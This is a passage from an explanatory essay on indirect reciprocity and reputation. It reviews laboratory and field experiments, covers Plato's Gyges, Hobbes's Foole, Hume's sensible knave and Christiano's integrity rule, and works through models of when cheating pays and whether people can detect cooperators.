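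Players with a public score also seem to have worked out how good a reputation was worth having. The most common public score was 4 out of 5, while the most common private score was 0. In every session, 4 was also the most profitable public score. It returned an average of 2.4 points per round, compared with 1.9 for a perfect score and 0.6 for a score of 1.

Twenty of the 80 players never helped while their score was private but helped several times once it was public. Sixteen did not respond consistently to visibility. About half of all players clearly favoured recipients with better records, including eight of the twenty who helped only in public.

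The differences in earnings are a problem for the evolutionary argument. Players who helped much more in public and ignored other people's records earned 1.23 times their session's average. Players who rewarded good records and cared little about their own visibility earned 0.69 times the average. If people imitated whoever earned most, those who exploit the system would soon displace those who sustain it. Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted this in 2001 from computer simulations of image scoring. Engelmann and Fischbacher think that a workable explanation needs observers with more information, as under the standing rule.

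The same weakness appears in how donors treated people with bad records. Donors whose scores were public distinguished less between good and bad recipients than donors whose scores were private. Ann faces the same problem under image scoring, where refusing a cheat damages her own record.

It is not clear that people allow for justified refusals, even when they have the information to do so. In one experiment that Engelmann and Fischbacher review, cooperation rose when donors learned about both the recipient's last decision and the person it had affected. In another, by Milinski and colleagues, players could follow everybody's full history, yet they helped people who had justifiably refused a cheat about as rarely as image scoring would predict. Players may have found it too much work to keep track of who deserved what.

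### When a reputation has consequences

A reputation earned in one kind of game can benefit a player in another. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) combined a helping game with a *public goods game*, the kind of shared-pot game that Wei and colleagues modelled. Donors in the helping game could see what the recipient had put into the pot. Engelmann and Fischbacher report that contributions stayed high when rounds of the two games alternated, but dwindled when players had eight public goods rounds in a row before any helping. Contributions also fell quickly once the experimenters announced that there would be no more helping rounds, while players who did not hear this announcement kept contributing.

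Engelmann and Fischbacher point out that a donor who refused to help a free rider had often lost money because of that same free rider, so the refusal was partly direct reciprocity. Another experiment by Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck avoids this problem. Players who gave money to UNICEF were more likely to receive help from other players, who had gained nothing from the donation.

In daily life people mostly learn about each other from talk. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2019), in *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, put 240 students at a Dutch university into 80 groups of three. Person A divided 100 units of money with person B. In half the groups B had to accept, as in a dictator game, and in the other half B could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, as in an ultimatum game. Person C then decided how much of another 100 units to entrust to A. The researchers tripled whatever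 C sent, and A chose how much to return to C. Half the groups knew from the start that B would rate A's behaviour and that C would see the ratings.

A gave B 53 units on average when B could gossip and 43 when B could not. The possibility of rejection made a smaller difference (52 against 45), which may be due to chance. Gossip did not make A more trustworthy later, when A decided how much of C's money to return and no further game followed. People who had faced gossip returned about the same share overall as people who had not. Those who had faced both gossip and possible rejection returned the smallest share, 23%, which gave C back 69 units for every 100 sent. These later differences are only suggestive, because each condition had just 20 groups and the researchers did not assign the conditions at random.

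In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the person who heard the gossip could act on it. Capraro, Giardini and colleagues (2016), in *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior*, varied what a rating could lead to. Their 962 subjects, online workers in the United States, played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which each player could keep 10 cents or give it up so that the partner received 20. Players who knew that their partner would rate them from one to five stars cooperated no more than players who had heard nothing about ratings. Telling players that the researchers would use the ratings to rank workers for a well-paid task made no difference either.

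In the last experiment, people played once without ratings and then again with them, knowing that another player would choose a partner from five people with different ratings. In one version, 20 of the 49 people who had defected in the first game cooperated in the second, and cooperation rose from 53% to 69%. In another version, 16 of 53 defectors switched. Only three of the 124 people who had cooperated at first stopped. The researchers conclude that being rated changes behaviour when the rating decides who gets chosen. But no group played twice without ratings, so some of the change may come from playing again. The promised extra round also never took place, which some players may have suspected.

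Players also cooperated much less with a partner who had one star, even though they didn't know how the partner had got it. Partners with three or five stars got no more cooperation than partners with no rating, so bad ratings had a larger effect than good ones. Defectors rated other defectors more generously than cooperators did, giving them 2.8 stars on average compared with 1.5.

In *Does observability affect prosociality?*, a meta-analysis, Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. They found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and acting for the benefit of others. If about half of all people help, this is roughly the difference between 43% helping when unobserved and 57% when observed. The correlation was 0.25 in studies where people's conduct could influence how others treated them later in the experiment, and 0.12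 in studies where it could not. It was 0.27 in repeated games and 0.11 in single ones. Later consequences and repetition often occur together, and when Bradley and colleagues analysed them jointly, only repetition still made a clear difference.

The correlation of 0.12 matters for the dispute about motives because people, on average, behave somewhat better when observed even if they can gain nothing from it within the experiment. They may want a stranger's good opinion for its own sake or be acting on a habit that benefits them elsewhere. Capraro and colleagues, however, found no such effect from ratings alone. Results also differed greatly between studies, four fifths of which came from Western industrialised countries. The average excludes many of the image-scoring experiments because they had no unobserved group for comparison.

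### Outside the laboratory

Laboratory subjects know they are being studied, and the sums at stake are small. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) tested whether people reward good records on a website whose members do each other services for free. They created new profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, and used them to send requests to members worldwide. Members were more likely to grant requests from profiles that showed past service.

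In *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) tested whether people help more when their neighbours can see it. They worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted to fit customers' air conditioners with a switch so that it could turn them down when demand was dangerously high. Customers who agreed would put up with some discomfort but make blackouts less likely for everybody. The researchers wrote to 1,408 residents and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, while others asked only for a code that didn't identify the resident to neighbours.

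The residents did not know that they were in an experiment, according to *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), a reprint of the article that describes the procedure. The wish to please a researcher therefore cannot explain the results:

| Who signed up | Sheet with codes | Sheet with names |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,408 residents | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Residents of apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
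| Residents of row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Another 1,005 residents, whose letters did not mention the public benefit | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Making names visible nearly tripled sign-ups. The company's usual $25 payment raised the sign-up rate by less than one percentage point, and Yoeli and colleagues estimated that it would take a payment of $174 to match the effect of visible names.

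Differences between groups of residents suggest that reputation was the reason. Neighbours in apartment buildings see more of each other, and owners expect to stay longer than renters, so apartment residents and owners have more reason to care about their reputation. Among renters and people in separate houses, the effect of names was too small to distinguish from chance. Owners and renters differ in other ways, but the pattern grew stronger when the researchers controlled for ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use.

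The comparison with the 1,005 residents is less convincing. Yoeli and colleagues expected visibility to matter less to people who did not see the programme as a public good, and it did, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. A resident may also sign up because she sees the name of a neighbour she respects, without thinking about her own reputation. Even with names on display, more than nine in ten residents did not sign up.

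### Help that no later partner would see

Some people in these experiments helped when it could not improve their reputation. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's game, donors helped 32% of the time when both scores were private, so they could neither reward a good record nor earn one. The value of a public score explains why the rate rose to 69% when donors had one, but not why they helped without one.

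Engelmann and Fischbacher consider several reasons why donors with a private score helped. Some may have wanted to help, or liked the fact that giving up 6 points gave someone else 15. Gratitude may have played a part, as in upstream reciprocity. Among donors with a private score who had helped in two of their last five turns, 61% helped if someone had just helped them and 34% if someone had just refused them, although this pattern was not consistent across sessions. The software also recorded every choice, so the donors were not strictly unobserved and may have cared what the experimenters thought. Finally, since every player had a public score for half of the game, they may have come to value a good score for its own sake.

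The working paper's figures allow a rough check of this last idea. Players whose score was private in the second half had just played 40 rounds with a public one. If they had formed a habit of helping in those rounds, they should have helped more than players whose private rounds came first, but they helped less, 31% of the time compared with 38%. Forty rounds may be too few to form a habit, though, and all the players already had much older habits.

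## Why a reputation earned in public might govern conduct in private

Indirect reciprocity gives people no reason to do good in secret, but reputation could still account for secret good deeds if people find it hard to behave one way in company and another way alone. The argument has five premises:

1. Much of what people do comes from habit, without a fresh decision each time.
2. Other people learn what a person's habits are from what they see, hear and infer.
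3. They trust the person according to what they believe those habits to be.
4. Over the years, being trusted is worth more than the gains from cheating on single occasions.
5. A separate habit of cheating only when nobody will find out is hard to keep up, or risky.

Anyone who wants other people's trust therefore does best with one habit of cooperating, which will also operate when nobody is watching.

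If Ann pocketed a ten-pound note while counting the takings alone at a tennis club bar, she would be ten pounds richer. Leaving it in the till would earn her nothing, because nobody would know she had left it. But if the habit that keeps her from stealing also makes her reliable about debts, keys and other people's secrets, she cannot drop it when she is alone without putting the rest at risk. Giving up the ten pounds is then worthwhile, because the habit benefits her overall.

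The experiments on image scoring and ratings support premise 3, give mixed results on premise 4, and provide little evidence about premises 1 and 5, on which the link between public and private conduct depends. Philosophers debated that link long before these experiments.

### Gyges, the Foole and the sensible knave

The oldest attack on this idea is in Plato's *The Republic*. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and says that nobody has "such an iron nature" that he would stay honest with the ring.

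The ring removes the risk in premise 5, because its owner can cheat in secret as often as he likes. The throne is a problem for premise 4, because a king needs his neighbours' trust much less than a shepherd does. Glaucon's claim that nobody would resist is probably too strong, since most employees in Cohn and colleagues' study returned even the wallets with the most money, although, unlike the ring's owner, they had no guarantee of secrecy.

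Socrates replies to Glaucon that injustice corrupts the soul, and that a corrupt soul is the worst misfortune a person can suffer. If he is right, people have a reason to be honest whatever others think of them. His reply does not support the argument from reputation, which Glaucon and his brother Adeimantus had asked him to leave out.

Thomas Hobbes answered a more practical opponent in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). This opponent, whom Hobbes calls the "Foole," argues that since each man must look after his own survival and contentment, he may reasonably break an agreement whenever breaking it benefits him. The temptation is strongest once the other side has done its part, because the Foole then has everything he was going to get from the agreement. He denies premise 4, that trust is worth more than a single gain.

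Hobbes replies that we should judge a decision by what a person could foresee, so a lucky result does not make a reckless choice wise. He adds that people cannot survive without allies where there is no government to protect them. A man who breaks his agreement, and so "declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so", will find allies only among people who are mistaken about him, and he cannot count on their mistakes.

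This argument works well against a Fool who makes his opinions known. A Fool who keeps quiet and cheats only when unobserved depends on other people's ignorance, which he can often count on. *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* therefore treats the covert Fool who breaks agreements over many years as the one most worth answering. One of its two answers is that his guilt will be deep at first and then accumulate, while his risk of detection grows with each agreement he breaks.

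In *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, Frank Lovett suggests that Hobbes's reply makes sense as an unfinished claim that it can be prudent to stop oneself from being fully prudent later. On this reading, which is closer to the argument from habit, the Foole would do better over a lifetime if he could not consider each opportunity to cheat on its merits.

The most troublesome of these characters is the "sensible knave" in the Conclusion to David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave accepts that trust is valuable and nearly always keeps his word. He thinks honesty is a good general rule with many exceptions, and he takes advantage of the exceptions on a scale too small to do society much harm. His selective honesty is the separate habit that premise 5 describes as hard to keep up or risky.

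Hume admits that it will be difficult to find an answer that satisfies such a man. He says that honest people find treachery too repugnant for any profit to make up for it, and that they prize their peace of mind. These are reasons only for somebody who already cares about being honest. But Hume also has an argument that a knave might accept. Knaves plan to cheat "with moderation and secrecy", but they give in when something especially tempting comes along, and then lose their whole reputation and any hope of being trusted again.

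Earlier in the same chapter, Hume describes how a concern for reputation could come to govern private conduct. People who want a good name often consider how their behaviour looks to others, and this habit keeps their sense of right and wrong alive. In the best of them, he thinks, it leads to "a certain reverence for themselves as well as others". If he is right, people who have spent years imagining how others would judge them are unlikely to stop when no one is watching. Hume offers this as an observation about human nature, without further evidence.

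David Gauthier's *Three against Justice* (1982) considered the shepherd, the Foole and the knave together. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf combined the shepherd and the Foole into an "invisible Foole", who has the shepherd's ring and can now also use it to look like somebody else. He can make an agreement in another man's shape, collect the benefit and vanish. He cares only about things such as money and other people's labour, so neither guilt nor concern for his soul restrains him. Other people cannot learn his habits, contrary to premise 2, and his separate habit for unseen cases is perfectly safe, contrary to premise 5. Real people can come fairly close to his position, for instance by wearing a mask to rob somebody or shopping with a stolen card number.

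Vanderschraaf gives two answers, both based on the Foole's long-term interest. One is that the ring may fail. Suppose a community forgives ordinary cheats once they have made amends, but never forgives anyone who turns out to have used a ring, because it has been punishing innocent people in that person's place. If the chance of exposure is 2% a year, a theft that was completely hidden at the time has about a one in three chance of coming to light within twenty years.

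The other answer applies even if the ring never fails. Each victim of an unexplained betrayal may permanently stop cooperating with everybody. This can start a collapse like the one in Kandori's model and leave the Foole no cooperation to exploit. Vanderschraaf concedes that neither answer is conclusive, since the Foole can't be sure that the people around him will be so unforgiving. The threat of a general collapse is weaker still against Hume's knave, who takes care to cheat too little to matter.

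### What a spotless record can show

The argument's main weakness is that a knave who cheats only when it is safe has the same spotless public record as someone who never cheats. Anyone who knows only their records will trust both people equally, so the knave gets the full benefit of that trust as well as the gains from cheating in secret.

Hobbes distinguished just men from just actions. A man who behaves well out of fear remains unjust, he wrote, because "his will is not framed by the justice" of the act but by what he stands to gain.

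In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 60 are always honest, 30 cheat only when they think it is safe, and 10 cheat openly. Public records expose the 10 open cheats, leaving 90 people with clean records, two thirds of whom are honest. If the other 30 never misjudge when cheating is safe, a clean record of forty years is no better evidence of honesty than a clean record of one year.

Now suppose that each selective cheat has a 10% chance each year of misjudging a situation and losing their clean record. After ten years, about 10 of the 30 still have one, and 85% of the people with clean records are honest. After twenty years, the figure is 94%. How well a public record predicts private conduct therefore depends on how often selective cheats make such mistakes.

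People who cheat only when it seems safe probably still damage their reputations, partly because they misjudge the risks. A room that looks empty may have a camera in it, a colleague may be standing in the doorway, and an owner may have counted the money in a wallet before losing it. A cautious cheat can also err the other way and pass up chances that were safe. But if cheating gains 10 and a ruined reputation means a loss of 200, a cheat who passes up a safe chance forgoes only 10, while one who is caught ends up 190 worse off. Even occasional overconfidence can therefore do more harm than frequent caution.

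Another reason is that people are impulsive, as Hume noticed. The economist Robert Frank built a theory on this weakness in *Passions Within Reason*. According to Collins (2012) in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank's main idea is that emotions commit people to acts they would reject if they calculated dispassionately. Guilt keeps them from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose by doing so.

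Guilt can help people act in their own interest. The gain from cheating is immediate, but the loss of trust comes later, and people tend to give too much weight to what comes first. Suppose cheating would bring Ben 10 today and cost him an average of 15 next year. When tempted, he counts next year's loss at half its size, so he compares 10 with 7.5 and cheats, which leaves him worse off. If cheating also makes him feel guilty today, and the guilt is as bad as losing 5, the immediate gain shrinks to 5, which is less than 7.5, so he doesn't cheat.

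Frank concluded that a good reputation is some evidence of character. People who are honest only out of prudence will sooner or later give in to a temptation they should have resisted, so those who keep a clean record for years probably have feelings such as guilt, which also restrain them when no one is watching. However, this explanation does not apply to patient cheats who feel no guilt, the people others would most like to identify.

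Finally, it takes effort to work out whether it is safe to cheat on each occasion. If one dealing in a hundred offers a safe gain of 10, and checking each dealing takes effort worth 0.2, a person uses effort worth 20 for every 10 they gain. This is a good reason to ignore small temptations, but a weak one for a bookkeeper who discovers that nobody ever audits a particular account, because she has to work that out only once.

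Habits also affect which options come to mind. In *Taking integrity literally*, Benjamin Hoffman says that his plans for getting what he wants mostly consist of telling people the reasons for it, and that concealing something takes him extra effort. He thinks this makes him worse at manipulating people but better at cooperating with them in the long run. If he is typical, practising openness weakens a person's talent for deceit, and practising deceit weakens the habit of openness, though plenty of successful swindlers seem to have managed both.

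### Christiano's integrity rule

The computer scientist Paul Christiano turned the argument into a decision rule for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their consequences are. His *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013) proposes that the right act is the one that would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. On a simpler version of consequentialism, a person should betray a friend's confidence whenever doing so would do slightly more good than harm. But people would not confide in someone whose theory recommended betraying them, so Christiano's theory recommends keeping their secrets.

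In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) made this easier to apply. He weighs the consequences of each option as usual, but pretends that choosing it would let everybody know that he is "the kind of person who picks that option".

Suppose Ben has told Christiano a secret and Christiano is thinking of passing it on. Under the rule, he has to weigh the downside of Ben having known he would do this, which is usually that Ben would never have told him. This is odd because Ben has already told him. Christiano's solution is to decide as if he did not yet know whether Ben would tell him the secret.

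He defends the pretence that everybody knows by considering how people really form expectations about him. They rely on their past dealings with him and with people like him, his reputation, his manner, and their own reasoning about what he would do. He thinks that each of these gives him some reason to act as he would want others to expect, and that the pretence is a good approximation to all of them together.

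Part of this defence depends on an unusual decision theory. Most theorists hold that a choice matters only because of what it causes. Christiano also takes into account that other people can predict his choice, and that people who think like him will probably choose the same way. Readers who reject this have fewer reasons to follow his rule, especially in private, where an act does little to change what anyone believes.

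Christiano's idea of integrity allows for some broken promises. He weighs the harm of breaking a promise against other harms, and he says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away the answer. He can do this with integrity because people who knew his rule could have predicted it.

Christiano does not try to show that honesty benefits him when nobody will ever learn what he did and the people concerned know nothing about him or anyone like him. But he thinks such cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. In his view, the expected penalty for behaving badly stays high until detection is almost impossible, rather than shrinking in proportion to the chance of detection, because people react more strongly to an offence that they were unlikely to discover. So somebody who would cheat under perfect secrecy may still have good reason not to cheat at all under near secrecy.

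In his example, Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly. Christiano gives three reasons why noticing should change her opinion of Bob about ten times as much in the 5% case:

- If she wants to deter Bob, she needs a penalty ten times as large when she catches him a tenth as often.
- She has much less evidence about what Bob does when he is hard to observe, so each piece of it counts for more. If Bob has 100 dealings of each kind, she sees about 50 of the easily noticed ones and 5 of the others. One offence among 50 suggests that he cheats 2% of the time, and one among 5 suggests 20%.
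- People are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when they are unlikely to get caught, and think that it reveals their real character.

The argument about evidence is the most persuasive of these, but it requires Alice to know which dealings were hard to observe and to judge them separately. A critic commenting on *Integrity for consequentialists* doubted that people do this. The critic wrote that observers can rarely tell how likely the culprit thought getting caught was, and often take rule-breakers for irrational people who assumed they would get away with it. The critic thought people will usually forgive one shady act if the culprit apologizes and makes amends, but not a series of them. Neither Christiano nor the critic had data on how people react, so the tenfold figure is a conjecture.

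People may also trust someone's honesty less if they think that person is honest because it pays. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) describes two surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Neither would kill a healthy patient to save several others, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would presumably choose Andrew as their surgeon, since Bob might miscalculate the risk or correctly judge that nobody would find out in their case.

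The post concludes that Bob, who wants patients, should try to acquire Andrew's revulsion in a form he cannot later argue himself out of. Readers objected that nobody can adopt a conviction just because it would be useful, and that Bob could pretend. Whether pretending would work depends on how well other people can read his motives. If the surgeons are a fair comparison, premise 3 needs strengthening, because people care why someone has a good habit as well as whether they have it.

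Hoffman, replying to Christiano, objects that the rule makes private conduct depend on who is judging it. His example is a householder in a Nazi state who could hide Anne Frank's family in the attic. If he imagines that all his neighbours know what kind of person he is, and he needs the goodwill of neighbours who support the regime, their disapproval becomes a reason to turn the family away. Christiano had answered that the neighbours would learn only that he would act subversively if his values were drastically opposed to theirs. Hoffman points out that it would be dangerous for him if Nazis believed even that. The example is extreme, but in any community a wish for trust will make people honest with strangers only if those whose trust they want care how strangers fare.

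Six years after the post, Christiano still broadly agreed with it, but with less conviction. He had come to think that some moral principles might not need to be justified by their consequences, and that his attempts to justify them that way had involved some motivated reasoning. He was also more hesitant about retaliation. In 2016 he had been willing to harm people who wronged him because they expected to get away with it, even if he gained nothing. Now he would mostly do so only if they had agreed to such a penalty beforehand. But he found some of the arguments from decision theory more convincing than before.

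Even the original post did not rest entirely on self-interest. Christiano guessed that the best level of integrity might be 100% for society and close to 100% for him personally. He chose to make up the difference because it would help the people around him at little sacrifice to himself.

### How unlikely detection has to be

How far Christiano's conjecture can protect honesty depends partly on the chance of detection and the size of the loss that follows. Suppose that a cheat gains 10 by cheating and loses 30 if someone finds out. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is 15, so cheating is a bad idea. With a 5% chance, the expected loss is only 1.5, and cheating leaves the cheat 8.5 better off on average. To keep the expected loss at 15, the loss on detection would have to rise tenfold, to 300.

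But nobody can lose more reputation than they have. If a person's whole reputation is worth 200, the loss can grow to make up for rarer detection only until it reaches 200, which happens when the chance of detection is 7.5%. After that the average cost falls:

| Chance of detection | Loss needed for an average cost of 15 | Actual loss | Average cost | Average result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
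| 50% | 30 | 30 | 15 | −5 |
| 10% | 150 | 150 | 15 | −5 |
| 7.5% | 200 | 200 | 15 | −5 |
| 5% | 300 | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| 2% | 750 | 200 | 4 | +6 |
| 0% | no loss is enough | none | 0 | +10 |

Cheating is profitable when the chance of detection is lower than the gain divided by the value of the reputation. If the gain is 5% of that value, the threshold is 5%. The more valuable the reputation, the lower the chance of detection must be. If a solicitor's good name is worth 10,000 to her, stealing 10 is profitable only if the chance of detection is below one in a thousand.

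The same figures show why it can be best to resist every unseen temptation, even if giving in to some of them would be profitable. Suppose the chance of detection is 1% on half of Ann's Saturday nights and 15% on the other half, when the club secretary has checked the till beforehand. If Ann could tell the two apart, she would gain by stealing on the safer nights. If she can't, the average chance is 8%, and stealing brings an expected loss of 16 for a gain of 10. Her best policy is then never to steal, even though she gives up a gain on the safer nights. This is the strongest form of premise 5, and it requires neither guilt nor impulsiveness.

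Repeated cheating increases the covert Fool's gains along with his risk of detection, so if a single offence is worthwhile, repeating it is too. If he plans to cheat 50 times, stopping if he is caught, and the chance of detection is 2% each time, he has a 64% chance of being caught and cheats about 32 times on average. At 10 each, he gains 318 and loses 127 in reputation on average. Repetition becomes irrational only if guilt builds up or each offence makes the next one easier to detect, for example because his victims compare notes.

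### Large gains and certain secrecy

The argument applies to many encounters that look unobserved, because the gain is small, the person has a lasting reputation, and there is some chance of being found out. If exposure would cost a hotel receptionist a job and reputation worth $20,000 to her, it is in her interest to keep a lost wallet containing $94 only if the chance of exposure is below about one in 200, and few people could be sure that it is.

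The receptionist is probably not weighing reputation against cash, though. People who did so should take larger risks for more money and return fuller wallets less often, but Cohn and colleagues found that people returned them more often. Reputation may explain why people have a habit of honesty, but the habit seems to respond to how much the owner would lose.

The argument fails when the gain from cheating exceeds the value of the reputation, even if detection is certain. Someone whose reputation is worth 200 gains by cheating openly for 250. The shepherd who can become king is in this position, and so is anyone with little reputation to lose, such as a traveller leaving the country for good or a man whom everybody already distrusts. Someone who stays honest in these circumstances must have a reason other than the value of trust.

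The argument also fails when secrecy is certain. If the chance of detection is exactly zero, the expected loss from cheating is zero, however valuable the reputation. A person with a firm habit may still cooperate, but that act brings her no reputational benefit, and she would be better off making an exception if she could do so without weakening the habit. People can rarely know that the chance is zero. Someone who does know it and still leaves the money in the till either has a habit she cannot suspend or cares about something besides her reputation.

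## Whether others can tell who will cooperate

People need cues besides a clean record, such as someone's face, manner or way of answering a question, to tell whether that person is honest or cheats only when it is safe. If people can read each other well enough, honesty could be an advantage even in a one-shot encounter, because a partner who senses it may cooperate.

### Gauthier's threshold

David Gauthier put this idea at the centre of *Morals by Agreement* (1986), in which he tried to show that moral conduct is rational. He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever earns him the most in each situation, so he defects in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

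If everyone could read everyone else's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them. They would not know whom to cooperate with if nobody's disposition could be read. Gauthier thought real people are *translucent*, meaning others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

The payoffs determine how well people have to read each other. Gauthier used payoffs of 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. This is a donation game with a cost of 1/3 and a benefit of 2/3, in which each player also gets 1/3 whatever happens. Let *s* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *m* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *x* the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained maximiser.

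A constrained maximiser gets 1/3 if she and her partner both defect. When she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, she gains another 1/3. When a straightforward maximiser exploits her, she loses 1/3. On average she earns

1/3 + *sm*/3 − (1 − *s*)*x*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gets 1/3 from mutual defection and gains another 2/3 whenever he exploits somebody, so he earns

1/3 + 2*sx*/3.

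She does better than he does if *sm* − (1 − *s*)*x* > 2*sx*. Dividing by *sx* gives

*m*/*x* > 2 + (1 − *s*)/*s*.

| Share of constrained maximisers | *m*/*x* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
| 90% | 2.11 |

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than cheats only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. The required ratio never falls below 2, because an exploiter gains twice as much as a successful cooperator. It is very high when constrained maximisers are rare, since most of their mistakes then benefit cheats.

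This account leaves out accidental exploitation, which Franssen (1994) added to Gauthier's argument in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. Suppose Ann and Cara are both constrained maximisers, but only Ann recognises the other. Ann cooperates and Cara defects, so Cara exploits Ann by accident. With Gauthier's payoffs, the threshold stays the same if *m* is the chance that one constrained maximiser recognises another and *x* is the chance that she mistakes a cheat for one of her own kind. A constrained maximiser gives up 1/3 whenever she recognises another and receives 2/3 whenever another recognises her, so she still gains *m*/3 on average. Experiments can estimate both chances.

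Franssen also doubts that the argument shows it is rational to choose this disposition. The argument may apply only to one person joining a population that follows fixed rules, because it takes *s* as given. If everyone faced this choice, *s* would depend on what they all chose. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier does not explain how people would come to internalise the disposition.

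### Frank's equilibrium

Robert Frank's theory of the emotions avoids Chiotis's objection, because nobody has to decide to feel guilt or sympathy. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush can expose a lie, but that being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage in dealings that require trust. In his model, cooperators and defectors differ on average in visible signs of emotion, such as posture, breathing and facial expression. Cooperators have to give up something to read these signs.

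Suppose the payoffs are 6, 4, 2 and 0, which are Gauthier's multiplied by six, and checking a partner reduces the checker's payoff by 1. A cooperator who checks deals only with other cooperators and earns 4 − 1 = 3 every time. One who doesn't check earns 4 with a cooperator and 0 otherwise, which averages 4*h* if a share *h* of the population cooperates. Checking is therefore worthwhile when 3 > 4*h*, or when fewer than 75% of people cooperate.

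If half the population cooperates, all the cooperators check their partners and earn 3 each. The defectors can then deal only with one another and earn 2, so the cooperators' share rises. If 90% cooperate, checking is no longer worthwhile, and cooperators who trust everybody earn 3.6. A defector then meets a trusting cooperator nine times out of ten and earns 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, so the defectors' share rises. The population settles at around 75% cooperators.

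Neither cooperators nor defectors can take over. Defectors thrive when so many people are honest that nobody bothers to check whether others will cooperate, but once cheating is so common that everybody checks, cooperators thrive instead.

The balance between cooperators and defectors depends on the cost of checking. At a cost of 0.4, cooperators settle at 90% of the population, because checking is worthwhile until defectors are quite rare. At any cost above 2, a cooperator who checks earns less than the 2 that defectors earn from one another, so defectors take over.

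This version of the model assumes that a cooperator who gives up some payoff to check a partner never misjudges them. Gauthier assumed that people can read others without giving up any payoff, but not reliably. Both arguments depend on how accurately people can identify a cooperator.

### Predictions after a conversation

Frank tested this with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. They put 99 people into groups of three strangers. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem friendly. Each person played the game with each of the other two and predicted their choices. The predictions were better than chance.

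Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five similar ones, for a total of 702 participants and nearly 1,400 predictions. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player expects a cooperator to cooperate divided by the odds that the player expects a defector to. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. If players expect half of all defectors to cooperate, a ratio of 2.19 means they expect 69% of cooperators to. With equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, they would be right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

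The experiments did not all agree. These are the four for which Sparks and colleagues calculated the ratio from the original data:

| Experiment | Conversation before the game | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Brosig | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | Groups of three or four, 25 minutes | 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | Groups of three, 30 minutes | 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | Groups of two or three, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 |

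Study 1 had the largest groups and found no accuracy at all. In study 3, the players' decisions were not kept secret, and without that study the pooled ratio falls to 1.99. Some participants in the newer studies already knew each other, although Sparks and colleagues found no sign that this accounted for the result. The researchers also left out players who had openly promised to defect. Partners always believed these players, so including them would have made people look more perceptive.

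When players talk before a game they already know about, they can discuss it and make promises, so predicting who will cooperate is partly a matter of spotting liars. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) wanted a setting closer to an ordinary first meeting. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes without mentioning any game. Each student learned only afterwards that they could keep $3 or give it up so that another member of the group would receive $6.

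Students cooperated in 66% of these decisions, but they predicted their partners' choices only about as well as chance. They guessed correctly in 109 of 206 cases, and chance alone would have given 108.1. In 87% of cases, they expected their partner to make the same choice they had made. This supports the idea that trust follows from the choice to cooperate, rather than the other way round.

Other students watched the conversations on video. Those who did not know beforehand that they would have to make predictions got 228 of 409 right, compared with 210.4 expected by chance, which is close to statistical significance. Those who did know got 213 of 411 right, which is not close to significance. An earlier study had found that people who crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands or face while talking gave less money afterwards. Manson and colleagues counted the same gestures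 and found that they did not predict cooperation.

Earlier studies of unannounced games gave more support to the idea that people can predict who will cooperate. In one study that Manson and colleagues review, strangers who had met face to face predicted each other's behaviour better than strangers who had only chatted online. In another, only people who were generally trusting made accurate predictions. Several studies have found that people can judge cooperativeness or honesty from photographs or short videos. Sparks and colleagues note that many of these provide little evidence about detecting cheats, because the people shown did not know a game was coming and had no reason to look more trustworthy than they were.

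### Whether the accuracy is good enough

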